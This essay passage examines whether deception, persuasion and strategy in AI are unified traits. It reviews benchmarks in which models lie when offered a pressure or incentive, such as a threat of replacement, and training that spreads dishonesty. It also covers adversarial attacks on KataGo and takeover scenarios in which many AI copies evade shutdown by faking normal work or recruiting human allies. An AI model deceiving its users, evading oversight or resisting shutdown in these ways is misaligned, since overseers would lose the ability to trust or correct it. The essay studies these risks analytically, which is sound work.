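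There is some evidence that people differ in how believable they are. Bond and DePaulo's second analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), covered 247 samples. After correction for measurement error, the standard deviation in judges' ability to spot lies was less than one percentage point. Speakers differed more, and some were more credible than others whether or not they were lying. Whether a lie succeeded depended more on the speaker's credibility than on any other difference between individuals. This makes credibility a better candidate for a trait than debaters' persuasiveness, which barely varied in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But it only partly supports the idea of a deceptive *ability*, because credibility helps people just as much when they are telling the truth.

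The judges in these experiments also had no evidence to check. A treasurer who claims that an account holds a million pounds may convince everyone in the room, but a bank statement will show whether the claim is true. To survive a check, a liar has to keep the story consistent with the evidence or tamper with the evidence. An AI that remembers everything it has told everyone, and can alter computer records, might do this far better than people. Studies of strangers judging strangers don't show how much better, because they leave out this part of deception.

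### What tests of AI deception test

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks by the kinds of deception they cover in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. All 50 test fabrication, such as an invented fact or citation. Only nine test omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. A car seller who truthfully praises the new brakes so that the buyer won't ask about the engine would do well on nearly all of these tests. A developer who trained a model to stop inventing facts could therefore see its deception scores improve while it misled people just as often in other ways.

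Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically creates false beliefs as deception, whatever its cause. A model may tell a user that a supplement cures anxiety because it has absorbed bad information, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it is pursuing a goal that the false belief serves. They call only the last case strategic deception and the others behavioural deception, which 58% of the benchmarks measure. They argue that behavioural deception is limited by what a model encountered in training, while strategic deception is limited only by the model's capabilities. The second claim is too strong, because a strategic liar's success also depends on what the audience can check, as the examples of the mechanic and the bank statement show.

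*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of AI agents' readiness to deceive. It has 1,532 tasks in 28 professional fields, each in a neutral and an "induced" version. The induced version keeps the facts and tools the same but adds a pressure (a missed deadline means replacement), an incentive, an opportunity (nobody will check the details) or a conflict between goals. An answer counts as deceptive if, for example, the agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

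The inducements raised the rate of deception in all nine models and all three kinds of task, by 42 percentage points on average. Four of the models show how much the results varied:

| | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
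| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → over 99% |

Grok 4.5 was the second most honest of the nine models in the neutral versions of the long tasks, but the least honest in the induced versions, where it deceived almost every time. It would therefore have passed a safety test that used only neutral tasks.

The published rates can also be compared with Hartshorne and May's results. Across the nine models, induced deception in tool use correlates at 0.56 with induced deception in long tasks, but coding correlates at −0.17 with tool use and −0.19 with long tasks. The average is 0.07, lower than among the schoolchildren, though with only nine models, several of them closely related, the true figure could easily be much higher. The models were more consistent within one kind of task. Their neutral and induced rates correlate at 0.75 in tool use and 0.80 in coding, but at only 0.30 in long tasks,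 where most of the induced rates are close to the maximum. So a model's ordinary behaviour gives some indication of its behaviour under temptation, mostly in the same kind of task.

More inducements to deceive didn't always produce more deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combination made the manipulation obvious. Extrapolating from the effect of a single inducement would have predicted a change in the wrong direction, although the study tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

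More capable models tended to deceive less in tool use and slightly more in coding, so deception did not consistently rise with capability. Deception was least common in software engineering (37%), where running the code can expose a false claim, and most common in medicine and the life sciences (74%). The difference may come from how easily claims can be checked or from something else about the work.

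None of these rates measures skill. The judge could see the facts and recognise the deception, so a lie too subtle for the judge to notice would have counted as honesty. Measuring skill requires an audience that doesn't know the truth. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few "impostors" secretly kill other players and then have to persuade the rest that they are innocent. Copies of the language model Llama 3.2 played every part. The impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and rarely told outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this was not reliably linked to winning, which depended far more on the number of impostors in the game.

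Readiness to deceive increased in this experiment, but success did not. Llama 3.2 is an old and fairly weak model, so the result doesn't indicate how well current models lie. Stronger impostors might not win more often in the same experiment either, because the players they had to fool would also be stronger.

### Deception without a reason to deceive

Unlike *DecepEval*, which gives models a reason to lie, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests for deception when the prompt gives no such reason. The researchers told 16 models which people in an invented group could contact which others, then asked whether a message could get from one person to another through a chain of contacts. For most models, the "intention" and "behaviour" scores rose together as the chains got longer. The intention score compares a model's accuracy when the chain is complete with its accuracy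 when a link is missing, so a large difference indicates a bias. The behaviour score is how often the model gets a hard question wrong after showing, on an easier one, that it knows the relevant fact.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough on its own to show deception, since a bias could be an honest mistake and a failure on a hard question could be a random guess. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception, but a biased guess would also produce them. A model might always answer easy questions correctly but lose track of long chains and then guess "connected" 90% of the time. It would answer correctly on 90% of complete chains and 10% of broken ones, which gives an intention score of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. On the broken chains, it would also get the hard question wrong and the easy one right 90% of the time. Both scores would be high and would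 rise with difficulty, even though the model hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

The finding that larger models don't always score lower is therefore weak evidence about honesty, because it may be about reasoning instead. Averaging these scores with *DecepEval*'s rates and the results of *Among Us* would combine mistakes, willingness to lie and success at lying, much as the car sellers' 18% did.

### Narrow training and wide dishonesty

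The best evidence that AI models have a general disposition to deceive comes from experiments that retrain them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security holes, and found that the models also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment extends to dishonesty. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and other copies on correct versions of the same material.

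The MASK test first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. On its factual questions, the copy trained on correct medical data scored 55.1 for honesty, and the copy trained on wrong medical data scored 38.0. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3. On a second test, DeceptionBench, training on severely wrong medical data raised the rate of deception from 22% to 34%.

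After training on ordinary data with just 1% bad medical answers mixed in, another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was about 25% less honest on MASK than the original model. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science showed no general decline, even when 5 to 20% of the data was bad answers. Training can therefore change how readily a model deceives without changing its abilities much.

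The spread was uneven, however. On the MASK questions about disinformation, training on insecure code lowered honesty from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. On DeceptionBench, training on severely insecure code barely changed the total, which went from 26.9% to 26.8%. Llama's rate of deception on that test also didn't rise steadily as bad medical answers made up more of its training data. The rate was 21% when they made up 5% of the data, 31% at 30%, and 27% at 50%.

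These experiments are still better evidence for a shared disposition than a correlation would be, because Hu and colleagues compared copies of the same model that differed only in their extra training. Something inside the model must link bad medical advice to lying under pressure. It may be a learned representation of the kind of speaker who gives careless or harmful answers.

That disposition seems to matter less than the situation. The severe medical training raised the odds of a deceptive answer on DeceptionBench by a factor of about 1.8, while *DecepEval*'s inducements raised the average odds of deception in tool-use tasks almost tenfold. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, and more intensive bad training might have a larger effect.

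If dishonesty were a single trait, with one level for each model, a tempting task could still raise every model's rate of deception enormously, but the models would stay in the same order. The order changed in *DecepEval*, where DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 5 in induced tool use, but less than a third as often in induced coding.

The evidence fits a general tendency to deceive, which training can raise or lower, along with strong tendencies specific to particular kinds of work. A developer who finds that a model has learned to give dishonest medical advice therefore has good reason to check its code too. But a model that reports test results honestly when anyone can rerun the tests may still hide a mistake in a patient's file.

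## Strategic skill

Strategic skill is easier to score than honesty, because a game has a winner. Around 1960 the physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system for chess that turns a player's results into one number. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, 800 points gives 0.99, and 1,200 gives 0.999. The formula puts no limit on ratings, but a score can't exceed 1. The first 400 points of a lead therefore add 0.41 to the expected score, and the third 400 add less than 0.01.

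Draws can limit the rating too, because nobody can beat an opponent who plays a faultless game of draughts. If the best human played faultlessly in 20% of games and lost the rest, even a perfect machine would average only 0.9 per game against that person, which is a lead of 382 rating points.

The size of a lead also depends on how much luck affects each match. Suppose one poker player wins 60% of 100-hand matches against another, a lead of 70 points. In 400-hand matches luck evens out more, so the same player would win about 69%, and the lead would double to 142 points although neither player had improved.

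### Where one rating fails

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that leads add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each lead is 147 points, so A should lead C by 294 points and win 84% of their games. But if C beats A 70% of the time, forming a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, all three players have the same average score and the same rating. The predicted win rate is then 50% in every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points.

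Ratings can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show this with a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose that Ann beats both Bob and Cat 55% of the time, and Bob beats Cat 95% of the time. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Ann averages 1.10 points per round and Bob 1.40, so Bob gets the higher rating although he usually loses to Ann. An AI could likewise top a leaderboard by beating weak opponents very reliably, yet usually lose to a particular lower-rated rival.

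Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, u and v, instead of one. The log-odds that player i beats player j are then

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If every v equals 1, this reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, which is Elo's model. Other values can produce cycles. The paper proves that any table of win rates is a sum of pieces like this, and that at most one of them ranks all the players in order. On records of real games, its method predicted results better than Elo ratings did.

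### Spinning tops

How much cycles matter may depend on how well the players play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up. The width at each height shows how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow at the upper end, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly. They found this shape in nine games.

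They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Two players could use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, and one could then lose on purpose according to an agreed table. The players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information before the result is settled, which is enough to distinguish 2^1000 strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play this way, so we can learn little from the proof about cycles among strong players.

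If the spinning-top account is right, a single rating describes players better as they approach perfect play, which would help in projecting strategic skill upwards. But the shape doesn't fit every game equally well. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength among versions of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II. A spinning top would have few cycles among both the weakest and the strongest players, so a strong correlation in either direction is a poor fit.

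### How amateurs could beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known exception comes from Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Even human amateurs could beat the new program. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

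KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the cycle spans amateur to superhuman play. This cycle doesn't refute the spinning-top model, because KataGo's rating came from opponents who played normally, and KataGo may have been much further from perfect play than that rating suggested.

In 2024 a follow-up study tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same attack.

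A machine can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that people can exploit. This is only limited comfort, because the attackers could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as many games as they liked, while people facing a hostile AI might get only one attempt.

### Depth of reasoning in people

Economists measure people's strategic reasoning by how many steps ahead they think when predicting one another's choices. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, should choose 33, and economists call this player level 1. A level 2 player expects the others to choose 33, and so should choose 22.

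If this depth were a trait, a level-2 player in one game should tend to reason deeply in another. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in 2015 with two families of games. In the first, players gained by slightly undercutting each other's numbers, and in the second, they tried to hit a target that depended on their opponent's guess. People's levels in the two families did not correlate, and knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family didn't help predict which would have the higher level in the second. Levels were fairly consistent within the undercutting games but not within the guessing games.

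This is good evidence against a fixed depth of reasoning, but weaker evidence against strategic skill. If everyone else in the two-thirds game chooses 33, the winning number in a large group is about 22, and a player who works through every step and picks 0 will lose. A skilled player adjusts their depth of reasoning to their opponents, so a changing level could be a sign of skill. Researchers need to compare how much people win in different games to find out whether skill persists across them.

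### Fifty new card games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for AI. They wrote a program that invents two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, so that no model could have memorized how to play them. From 2,000 usable games, they chose 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve language models played 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones played in September. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither benefited from better cards. Average strength ranged from +0.72 chips per game for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B.

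They then had ten models play new games and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means exactly the same order:

| New games | Rank correlation with the original 50 |
|---|---|
| Ten more from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six separate games, one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, pooled | 0.95 |

The last six were three card games, a board game, a market in which two firms compete, and a contract negotiation. The results are impressive, but five of the ten models were strong and five were weak. A new game that only separated the strong five from the weak five, and ordered each group at random, would still give an average rank correlation of 0.76. The results for single games are not much better than that. The correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 also require some agreement on the order within the groups.

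Strategic skill might also just be general capability. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. LMArena's ranking correlated at 0.72 with the pooled results on the six new games. With LMArena scores held constant, results on the original 50 games still correlated at 0.90 with the new results, though with only ten models the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena also measures what people like in an answer, so a test of difficult reasoning might have explained more of the skill shared across games.

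Even within these games, a model's average strength leaves a good deal of the variation in results unexplained. After allowing for chance, it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in results on individual games, and about 60% if the very weak Llama model is excluded. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the new board game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games.

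### How close the models are to perfect play

For 27 of the 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average over the two seats. The five strongest models they tested against it broke even (−0.004 chips per deal, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip). In the games the researchers could score, GPT-6 Astra chose a best move 99.1% of the time, so it has almost nothing left to gain against a perfect opponent in these games.

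There may be more to gain against an imperfect opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, which breaks even on average against everyone. But choosing paper wins every time against someone who always plays rock. Shadarevian and colleagues tested models on this kind of skill against programmed opponents in five games, scoring the worst possible response 0 and the best 1. When told the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01, which is perfect within the margin of error. Without that information, they scored 0.81 and 0.71.

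Better knowledge of the opponent would therefore have helped, but each match was a single deal, so the models had little chance to gain it. Reasoning about the opponent was also the only kind of reasoning in the study that wasn't associated with higher winnings in the games that seemed to call for it.

The strongest models were also predictable, nearly always giving the same answer where the equilibrium strategy mixes two moves at random. An opponent who knew this could have gained only about 0.06 chips per deal from them, but in rock-paper-scissors such an opponent could win nearly every round.

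These near-perfect results apply mostly to the simpler games. Most of the other 23 were too large to solve. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games. Higher stakes explain part of this difference, but the gap was still 1.35 times as wide after adjusting for them.

### Ten familiar games

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on ten known games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team game of word clues. By November 2026 the models had played 147,015 matches on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The researchers fitted one Elo rating per model, weighting every game equally.

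Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, 68 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives it an expected score of about 0.60 against that model. It had played nine of the ten games, and came first in six, second in two and last in Dots and Boxes, a children's game of drawing lines to close squares. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in that game, 907 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, whose expected score against it was therefore about 0.005.

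Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost equal overall ratings in the first release (247 and 243) but very different strengths. Their direct matches went as follows:

| | Won by Claude Opus 5 | Drawn | Won by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

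Ten decisive bargaining games are too few to prove much, but the two models' ratings against the whole field (152 and 218) confirm the difference. Claude Opus 5 is better at board games except chess, so even a description with two abilities, one for board games and one for dealing with opponents, doesn't quite fit.

Effort may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as GPT-5.6 Sol in the four board games it won, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more than twice as much in poker and bargaining. If the models had used the same effort in every game, their profiles might have looked more alike.

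The published ratings also show how closely model rankings match across games. Among the 28 models with poker ratings, the rank correlation is 0.77 between Four in a Row and Lines of Action, which are both board games, 0.52 between chess and Lines of Action, 0.39 between poker and bargaining, and 0.34 between chess and poker. With 28 models, each figure could easily be off by 0.2 or more, but the range is wide. Strategic skill in these games looks like a set of loosely related abilities.

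Shadarevian and colleagues found much closer agreement, perhaps because their ten models differed more in ability and most of their games were card games. The two studies can disagree even about card games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished level with the leaders in the 50 generated betting games but 27th out of 28 in Game Arena's poker, so the first result was a very poor guide to the second. The cause is uncertain. The generated games were single deals, while a poker match lasted 100 hands against the same opponent, and the studies may also have used different settings.

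### From games to politics and war

There is some evidence that strategic skill carries over to more realistic situations. In Shadarevian and colleagues' negotiation, models that ranked higher in the card games tended to claim more of each deal (a rank correlation of 0.82). In 2022, Meta's AI Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. But Cicero could play only Diplomacy, where every player agreed on the rules and on what counted as winning.

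In politics, unlike chess, the players can change the rules. A government can find an ally, amend an election law or delay a vote. A model's skill at choosing from a list of legal moves is therefore weak evidence of whether it would think of moves that nobody had listed.

Foreseeing consequences several steps ahead is also hard, even when the rules are exact. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to work out the position after given moves. The best model got the next position entirely right 95.6% of the time, and results worsened as the number of moves grew. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get ten successive positions right only 64% of the time. Current models are probably more accurate,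 but in a war they would have to predict consequences without a complete set of rules.

Slow feedback is a bigger problem. An observer needs about 100 results to tell a strategist who wins 60% of contests from one who wins half. A Go program can play that many games in minutes. A country that fought a war every ten years would need a thousand years, by which time weapons, borders and enemies would have changed. An AI can practise in simulated wars, but it will also learn the simulation's errors.

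Finally, real opponents adapt. KataGo's attackers succeeded because it kept making the same mistake. People who lost to an AI's plan once would look for its weaknesses, copy its methods or refuse to play. The AI could adapt too, perhaps much faster, and neither evaluation shows which side would gain more. The generated games allowed no learning between deals. A poker match of 100 hands leaves room to adapt, but the ratings don't separate that skill from other skills.

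### What the tests cover of Bostrom's superpower

Bostrom's strategizing superpower combines planning, forecasting, prioritizing and analysis to achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. Games test part of the planning and some of the ability to overcome opponents. Forecasting contests test another part of the superpower, and AI teams have matched professionals in them.

The goals in these games are short-term. In the 50 generated games, a model made only two or three decisions per match. Chess took about 42 turns a side, and the longest contest, 100 hands of poker, took about 258 decisions. None of the games required a model to pursue a plan for months or to decide which of several contests was worth entering. Setting priorities is mostly that second kind of decision.

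The tests also provide little evidence about the level Bostrom has in mind, which is substantially above the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Both evaluations ranked AI models against one another, without human players. GPT-6 Astra played the solved card games almost perfectly, so a human expert could do little better at them. For the harder games, the ratings don't show whether any of the models would beat a good human player, let alone a general staff with its own computers.

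## Risk arguments that do not need an unbounded trait

Suppose that persuasion, deception and strategy are separate abilities, that each depends heavily on the situation, and that each has a ceiling only slightly above the most skilled people. Most of the five premises would then be false. AI could still be dangerous because there is a great deal of it, because it is slightly better than whoever opposes it, or because it has several good skills at once. Each of these arguments has its own premises.

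### Many copies of a human-level system

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity without being much smarter than people. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for each running copy, so the computing power used in training would also pay for

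10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. Its owner could run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

Those figures were rough guesses about 2036. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that if the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 ran today's most capable models day and night, the models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. But many competing companies will own those chips, and hours of work don't show how well an agent can replace a person.

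Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to coordinate and to share an aim that conflicts with people's, which he assumes for the sake of argument. The AIs would have to keep people from switching them off, too. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies to rent servers, or fake signs of normal work on their owners' computers. One objection is that companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would balance one another. Karnofsky answers that only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter, but this is true only if the defenders' AIs join the attack. Otherwise, most of the 300 million copies might be working for people who want to stop the rest.

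Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that corporations already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, and that people keep the resulting problems more or less under control. A corporation is a fair comparison for a large group of human-level AIs. As Grace acknowledges, though, the people who make up a corporation can restrain it from inside. AIs that all shared a hostile aim would have no such restraint.

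Grace also doubts that individual intelligence is the source of human power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single AI somewhat smarter than a person therefore probably couldn't outdo a whole society at making weapons. This is a good argument against relying on one extreme mind, but it supports Karnofsky's case, because 300 million copies are more like a society than a genius. Grace accepts that enough AI labour could take over the world, and treats how much would be enough as an open empirical question.

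How well the copies' work combines also matters. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly speeds up problem solving and does much less to make harder problems solvable. In Grace's example, the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve a 10. Society as a whole can't either, and adding more people of the same ability might not help.

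Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Experiments need chips, so a chip shortage may explain part of the difference. The figures still show that a huge increase in AI activity can bring a small increase in one kind of useful work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies the same gap in forecasts of explosive growth, which must estimate how much research effort a society can use at once, as well as how much it can produce.

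Large groups of agents can be very effective on some problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that smooth fluid motion can break down, a question open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents did the work in 88 hours, which equals about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. However, the result doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the ability of the model, which OpenAI had not released. A computer can also check a proof, so the agents could rely on one another's results.

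Karnofsky's supporters and critics therefore need to know how much more a thousand copies can achieve than one when no computer can check the work. They also need to know whether the copies would cooperate against people, which a measure of their output wouldn't show.

### A hundred attempts at 5%

Many copies can also make many attempts. Suppose that an AI wants to trick its way into a company's computers, and that its chance of fooling any one employee can never exceed 5%, however capable it becomes. If 100 copies each approach a different employee, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

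1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

or 99.4%. The AI almost always gets in, although its ability has a low ceiling.

But the employees may all have had the same security training, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when attempts are correlated, the formula for independent attempts gives only an upper limit on the chance of success. In the extreme case, 5% of companies have a weakness that makes every attempt succeed and every attempt fails at the rest, so a hundred attempts on a company have the same 5% chance of success as one.

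The possibilities in between vary widely, even though the average chance per attempt is always 5%:

| Companies the AI might face | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| All equally vulnerable, with independent attempts | 99.4% |
| All vulnerable, but some far less than others | 69% |
| 34% vulnerable, the rest impossible to fool | 34% |
| 5% defenceless, the rest impossible to fool | 5% |

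The two middle rows also have the same correlation between attempts (0.1). In both, an attempt that follows a success at the same company has a 14.5% chance of working. But in the second row, the AI could reach a 99% chance of success with about 230,000 attempts, compared with 90 if attempts were independent. In the third row, its chance could never exceed 34%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that, in general, the average success rate and the correlation together don't determine where the chance of success levels off as attempts are repeated.

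Differences in difficulty between targets affect how quickly repeated attempts succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at "jailbreaking" AI models (getting them to break their own rules). On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does when attempts are independent. The average across many problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems were extremely hard.

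Failed attempts can also warn the defenders. Suppose the copies try one at a time, and each failure has a one-in-five chance of making the company block them all. Even if the attempts are otherwise independent, the AI's chance of ever getting in is then only

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.21

Repetition is also less useful when the AI can't recognize a success. Bay and Yearick distinguish between producing a right answer in one of many attempts and knowing which attempt it was. An AI can tell when it has broken into a computer, but if it has written 100 plans for winning a war, it may not know which would work until it has tried one.

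Shared causes don't always favour the defenders. Suppose a plan needs at least 20 successes in 100 attempts, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the plan works about once in ten million times. If they all succeed or fail together, it works 5% of the time. Using the same software everywhere may therefore make it less likely that any break-in happens, but far more likely that defences fail everywhere at once.

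To judge this argument, we need to know how often attempts fail for the same reason and how quickly defenders notice. A success rate from separate tests doesn't provide either figure.

### A small lead over an opponent

Suppose someone discloses a flaw in widely used software. The defender's AI needs ten hours to repair it, the attacker's AI needs nine to exploit it, and no possible AI could do either in under eight. The attacker's AI is close to the limit and takes only 10% less time than the defender's, but it still gets in before the repair. Reaching the eight-hour limit would help the attacker little, but it would lose the race if it took eleven hours, so the opponent's speed matters more here than the limit.

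When luck affects the outcome, a small lead has a large effect only over many contests. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent contest has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. The argument from relative advantage therefore requires either many contests or little luck. It also assumes that the loser can't catch up, and that winning brings enough power to matter.

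Grace agrees that competitive tasks can leave a lot of room to gain from higher ability, because the prize goes to whoever is better. But if both sides improve, neither gains. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as before. AI should also be compared with people who have the latest tools. An AI system that makes art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use AI art programs. AI's lead of a few points over champion debaters might disappear if the debaters could use AI to write their replies.

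Tools help less when there is no time to consult them. Someone who can multiply in their head has an advantage over a calculator user in a supermarket, but not when choosing a mortgage. Grace therefore expects AI agents to keep an advantage over people with tools mainly in fast exchanges and rapidly changing strategic situations. Cyberattacks may be an example, though defenders can let their own AI act without waiting for a person.

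Even a lasting lead in ability might not overcome an opponent's other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Grace notes that elephants don't rule gnats and cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The income figures show that being smarter doesn't automatically bring control over everyone else, but they are weak evidence about machines, because people with high IQs can't copy themselves or work a thousand times faster.

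Grace asks whether someone called Charlotte, who is more intelligent than David but has fewer resources, will eventually have more control than David. That depends on how fast each person's resources grow. Suppose David starts with 100 times Charlotte's resources and increases them by 5% a year. If Charlotte's grow by 10% a year, she needs about 99 years to catch up, and David has plenty of time to respond. If they grow by 50% a year, she needs about 13 years.

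The dispute over relative advantage is therefore about how far an AI acting for itself would be ahead of people with the best tools, and whether it could turn that lead into faster growth before they responded.

### Several good skills at once

An AI with no extreme skill may still be powerful if its skills add up. Whether they do depends on the task. The table below compares a leading human organization with two hypothetical AI systems that develop medicines. Each figure is the number of drugs handled in a year.

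| | Human organization | Even AI | Lopsided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding drugs | 100 | 130 | 250 |
| Testing them | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Getting approval | 100 | 130 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 390 | 390 |
| Minimum | 100 | 130 | 40 |

If each system sells the three services separately, at the same price per drug, its income depends on the total. The two AI systems earn the same, because the lopsided one's skill at finding drugs makes up for its weakness at getting approval. If every drug has to go through all three steps, the number of finished medicines depends on the minimum. The even AI still beats the human organization, but the lopsided one finishes only 40 drugs a year. Its output would double if its worst skill doubled, but improving its best skill would not increase it.

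A projection of one trait is least useful when the minimum rule applies. AI could still be dangerous under that rule, because a system 30% better than people at every step would finish 30% more work.

In a plan to gain power, earning money is close to the additive case, since money from trading buys the same servers as money from programming. Keeping the servers, hiding them and defending them are more like successive steps, because failing at one can ruin the plan. An AI can sometimes pay someone else to do the step it is worst at, but legal rights and people's trust may be harder to buy. Grace also expects that people would own the AIs and keep what they earned, in which case the AIs might not have the money either.

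Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply something like the minimum rule to society. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster.

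Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. If research requires choosing worthwhile problems as well as solving well-defined ones, AI's progress at solving them may soon add little unless it also gets better at choosing. The reviewers' verdict applies only to the agents tested, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer ones.

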